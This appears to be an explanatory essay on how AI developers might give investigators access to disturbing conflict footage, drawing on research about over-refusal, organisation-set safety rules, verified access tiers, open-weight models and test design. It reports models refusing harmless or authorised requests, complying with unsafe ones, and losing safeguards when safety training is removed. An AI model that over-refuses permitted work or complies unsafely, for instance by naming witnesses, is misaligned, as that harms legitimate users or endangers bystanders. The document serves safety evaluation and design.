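A developer could make a model less cautious and mistake this for better judgement. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a more psychologically informed way. After training, the model's refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous fell from 13.2% to 3.6%. But its refusal rate on 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording also fell, from 59% to 17%, probably because the model treated those requests as outside the subject of its training. These rates imply that the model also became worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, falling from about 1.3 to 0.8.

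### Settings controlled by an organisation

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one model could follow many organisations' safety rules without retraining for each. An authorised person at each organisation describes what the model may and may not produce. The AI provider reviews the description, changes it if necessary, and supplies a version of the model with those rules in its instructions. Other staff can't change the rules. One set of test rules, for a games company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

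Giving the rules to an ordinary model didn't work well, so the researchers trained models on 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses under different rules. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, as shares of all test prompts.

| Version of the model | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions only | 23.7% | 2.0% |
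| Extra training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Extra training, and the model checks its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% |
| Extra training, tested on subjects left out of that training | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Safety training removed, rules in the instructions | 15.8% | 34.3% |

The extra training more than doubled both the useful answers and the answers that broke the rules. The researchers' main score still rose from 0.18 to 0.41, because a helpful answer within the rules offsets an equally helpful one that breaks them. That scoring might suit a games company, but a newsroom that names a witness can't make up for it with one more good transcript.

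Human raters also judged answers to 200 prompts written for five realistic organisations. They found 77% of the trained model's answers helpful and within the rules, and 8% helpful but against them. Requests that the rules only partly allowed were especially difficult. An editor could easily make such a request about the market clip, for example by asking the model to describe and name everyone in a frame.

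These tests used only text. When Song and colleagues tested models on images under changing policies, many did better at judging violence than privacy, which depends on finer details and more precise exceptions. An organisation's settings may therefore work better for allowing pictures of bodies than for controlling who gets identified.

### A verified tier with narrow limits

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that a developer can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. An investigator could then accept the refusal or show credentials, and nobody would lose access they already had. Wybitul also considers requiring verification for some answers that are now freely available, and argues that this is already worthwhile for pathogen biology. An access tier for disturbing footage should leave transcripts and descriptions open to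 everyone.

The system also has to treat members and non-members differently. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to do this with medical and legal questions. A small model rewrote each question in slightly different vocabulary depending on whether the user was authorised, and the researchers trained a larger model to answer or refuse based on that vocabulary. GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of restricted questions from unauthorised users in every test set, but it also refused 15% of authorised users' questions in one legal test. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini failed to refuse 36% of medical exam questions from unauthorised users. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

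The contract for a footage tier should list permitted tasks rather than professions. It might let an investigator match a face across the clips in one case file and work out where the camera stood, but it wouldn't allow a web search for the face. A developer whose policy bans this kind of face matching, as Anthropic's does, would have to add an exception first. Joining the tier shouldn't change the rules on child sexual abuse material, praise for attacks, or fakes meant to pass as real.

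Each person should have a separate account that expires when the case closes, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. This limits the use of a stolen password and makes it harder for a newsroom's access to spread to other desks. Renewal has to be quick enough for urgent court requests.

Rejected applicants should be told why and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who face structural barriers to getting recognised credentials. For an exiled reporter, this could mean a reference from an editor or a press freedom group instead of a passport. If the developer suspects an existing member, it could suspend face matching during the appeal but leave transcription and description available, as they are to everyone else.

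An outside auditor could repeat a sample of access decisions, compare rejection rates for freelancers and large organisations, and try to gain access with false credentials. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats auditors' access as a separate class across its more capable tiers. Auditors need such access to test a system without pretending to be journalists.

The logs should let the auditor check what happened without creating a second archive of the footage. A developer could record the account, the time, the task and a hash of the clip, while the member keeps the clip and the wording of the request. If someone questions the request later, the member produces the file and the auditor checks its hash against the log. But an army with the same file could compute an ordinary hash and search stolen logs to learn who had studied the clip. Adding a key to the hash calculation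 prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The logs would still show which organisation was matching faces and when, so few people should be able to read them, and the developer should delete them after a set time.

The developer couldn't search these logs for someone who was slowly tracking a witness, so software would have to check for this before deleting the content.

### An open-weight model on local machines

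An organisation that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a provider with the market clip. More models have recently become available for this. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which it designed for local use, on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark Open takes text, images, video and audio but is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026).

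Even at four bits per parameter, the weights of Meta's model would take about 408 GB of memory, compared with about 17.5 GB for a 35-billion-parameter model. A small archive could start with less memory. Tencent's WeMM-Video-2B handles sound and video and needs at least 8 GB of graphics memory, according to Local Model Watch's *「WeMM-Video-2B-NVFP4」音声と映像を統合理解する2Bのマルチモーダルモデル* (2026).

Besides writing descriptions, local models can answer questions about video and point to objects in it. Ai2, a research institute, released Molmo 2, which does both, in versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The strongest video models were still proprietary when *Molmo2* appeared, but *Molmo2* reports that even those could not point to things or track them precisely. An investigator could use tracking to follow a rifle through the market clip. The same tracking would work on a bystander, and no provider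 would be monitoring how the local model was used.

Benchmark scores don't show how well these models would handle footage of a massacre. Video-MME, a common test, has 900 videos, and Epoch AI's *Video-MME* lists knowledge clips, film and television, sport and everyday life among their subjects. An organisation should first try a model on clips that its staff have already described.

The organisation then becomes responsible for every safeguard except the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't recall downloaded weights. Removing the refusals is a poor way to get more useful answers. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama, the model gave fewer helpful answers within the rules and far more that broke them.

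An archive could add an open guard model such as *SingGuard*. Its fast mode returns a quick verdict, while its slow mode also explains how the archive's rules apply. The slow mode would suit a request to follow one person across several clips. But SingGuard works with text and images, so it could miss something that is only in the soundtrack. Someone also has to write the rules, secure the machines and check how colleagues use them, which would be a lot of work for an archive with three staff.

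*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a compromise in which everyone can download the same weights but some abilities work only with a key. In its experiments, a key unlocked a new language, the ability to follow instructions and a set of invented facts, none of which leaked into the public version. Nobody has shown that this works for matching faces. It would also be hard to make this kind of access expire, because a copied key would keep working on an offline machine.

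### Matched requests

A developer could test any change to its own service with pairs of requests that differ in only one respect.

| What stays the same | Should get an answer | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| The frame and an ordinary account | Describe the man in the green jacket | Find out his name |
| The clip and an ordinary account | Cut a 20-second version for a court exhibit | Cut a 20-second version that celebrates the pilots |
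| A request to match a face within a case file | A verified investigator sends it | An ordinary user who claims to be an investigator sends it |
| The clip and a verified account | Draw a plan of the strike | Make a fake video with more bodies, to pass off as real |

Some pairs of requests should get the same response. For example, a request to describe the wounds should get the same response whether or not the user claims to be a pathologist. The test should also vary the wording, as Ren and colleagues did when they phrased one image-description instruction in 100 ways.

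Both requests in a pair should normally come with the same image, because adding an image can itself change the result. In their signal detection study, Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. A harmful picture can also weaken refusals. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image but 76.9% with one.

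The scoring has to separate different kinds of refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses four labels: an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of visual evidence, a refusal for safety reasons, and a refusal with no clear reason. If a frame is too blurred to show whether a motionless man is dead, the model may be right not to say, so its refusal shouldn't automatically count as over-refusal. A test of a whole product also needs a label for requests that a filter blocks. If the model answers a forbidden request to identify someone with the wrong name, that should still count as unsafe compliance, since it could put a stranger in danger.

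The developer should then send the requests from ordinary accounts, with all the usual filters on, before and after it introduces the tier. It should score over-refusal and unsafe compliance separately. A rise in unsafe compliance would mean that the looser safeguards were affecting accounts outside the tier, while a rise in over-refusal would mean that people outside it had lost help they used to get. Because other updates could also change the results between the two dates, it is better to keep the old version running and test both in the same week, or to introduce the tier for only some accounts at first. Wybitul also suggests such partial rollouts.

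### How many requests are enough?

Suppose ordinary accounts get an unsafe answer to 3% of forbidden requests before the change. The developer wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point or more, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. This means that a change which really raised the rate by one point would pass only 5% of the time, and a change with no effect would pass 80% of the time. The number of requests needed in each group is:

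n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,600

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the z values for the 5% and 80% targets, and 0.01 is the rise to rule out. If 108 of 3,600 requests (3%) produced unsafe answers before the change, the developer could accept up to 119 unsafe answers in 3,600 requests afterwards. With 120, a rise of one percentage point would still be plausible.

A test of 200 requests can't provide this assurance because it would produce only about six unsafe answers in each group, and chance alone could easily make that four or nine. Small samples are better at detecting large benefits. About 195 allowed requests per group would be enough to detect a drop in over-refusal from 25% to 15% with the same error rates.

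Halving the rise that a test must rule out makes the test four times as large. For requests to identify witnesses, even a rise of half a percentage point might be too much. If the baseline for those requests was 0.5% and the developer wanted to rule out a rise of a quarter of a point, it would need about 9,850 requests per group. These requests also need a separate score, because thousands of easy refusals of celebratory edits could hide a few more cases of the model naming a witness.

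Sending the same requests to the old and new versions can reduce the total number of requests needed. If the responses to only 2% of requests changed from safe to unsafe or back, sending about 1,240 requests to both versions would be enough to rule out a rise of one percentage point in unsafe responses.

The formula for 3,600 requests assumes each request is independent, but requests about the same clip tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the test asks 20 questions about each of 180 clips, and results for the same clip have a correlation of 0.2. The 3,600 requests provide only as much information as 3,600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 750 independent ones. The developer needs more clips, which conflicts with the aim of showing as few real deaths as possible.

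### Building the test without spreading the images

Staged and generated scenes can provide much of the variety without using real victims. Wu and colleagues made their training pairs by editing images with open-weight models, because proprietary models may refuse such edits. Designers of a footage test could use the same method, but they should never edit photographs of real victims, because that would produce fake evidence of real crimes.

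Models may respond differently to real footage, so the test still needs some. An archive could keep the clips on its own machines, run the requests there or through an account with no data retention, and send the developer only the scores. A substantial difference between the results for real and staged scenes would show that the staged ones were a poor substitute. Where the archive can't share a clip, it can still publish the requests, labels and scoring rules, much as Song and colleagues recommend for images whose licences forbid redistribution.

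Song and colleagues also used a labelling method that could reduce how often people look at each picture. Their system recorded facts about an image, such as whether it contained a weapon or a corpse, and then automatically worked out the right decision under each policy. Three AI models supplied the facts, and all three agreed on 97.5% of them, though unanimous answers can still be wrong. For the market clip, one person could record the two bodies, the child and the shop signs, and the test could reuse that record for every request. Other raters could then score many answers from the text alone, since they don't need to see a face to notice that the model has named someone.

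People who do look at the images should be able to skip any they don't want to see, as Song and colleagues' raters could. The test should record which images they skip, because otherwise the most disturbing ones could get the least checking without anyone noticing.

Writing the forbidden requests can be distressing too, even without pictures. Pendse and colleagues distinguish watching harmful material from playing the part of someone who wants to produce it. They cite an experiment in which people became stressed when giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was virtual. A tester who spends weeks imagining how a militia would hunt for witnesses may react similarly. A developer could have testers write a few of these requests and use a model to vary them. It should also pay for testers' mental health care, since many aren't full-time employees and may not have it through work.
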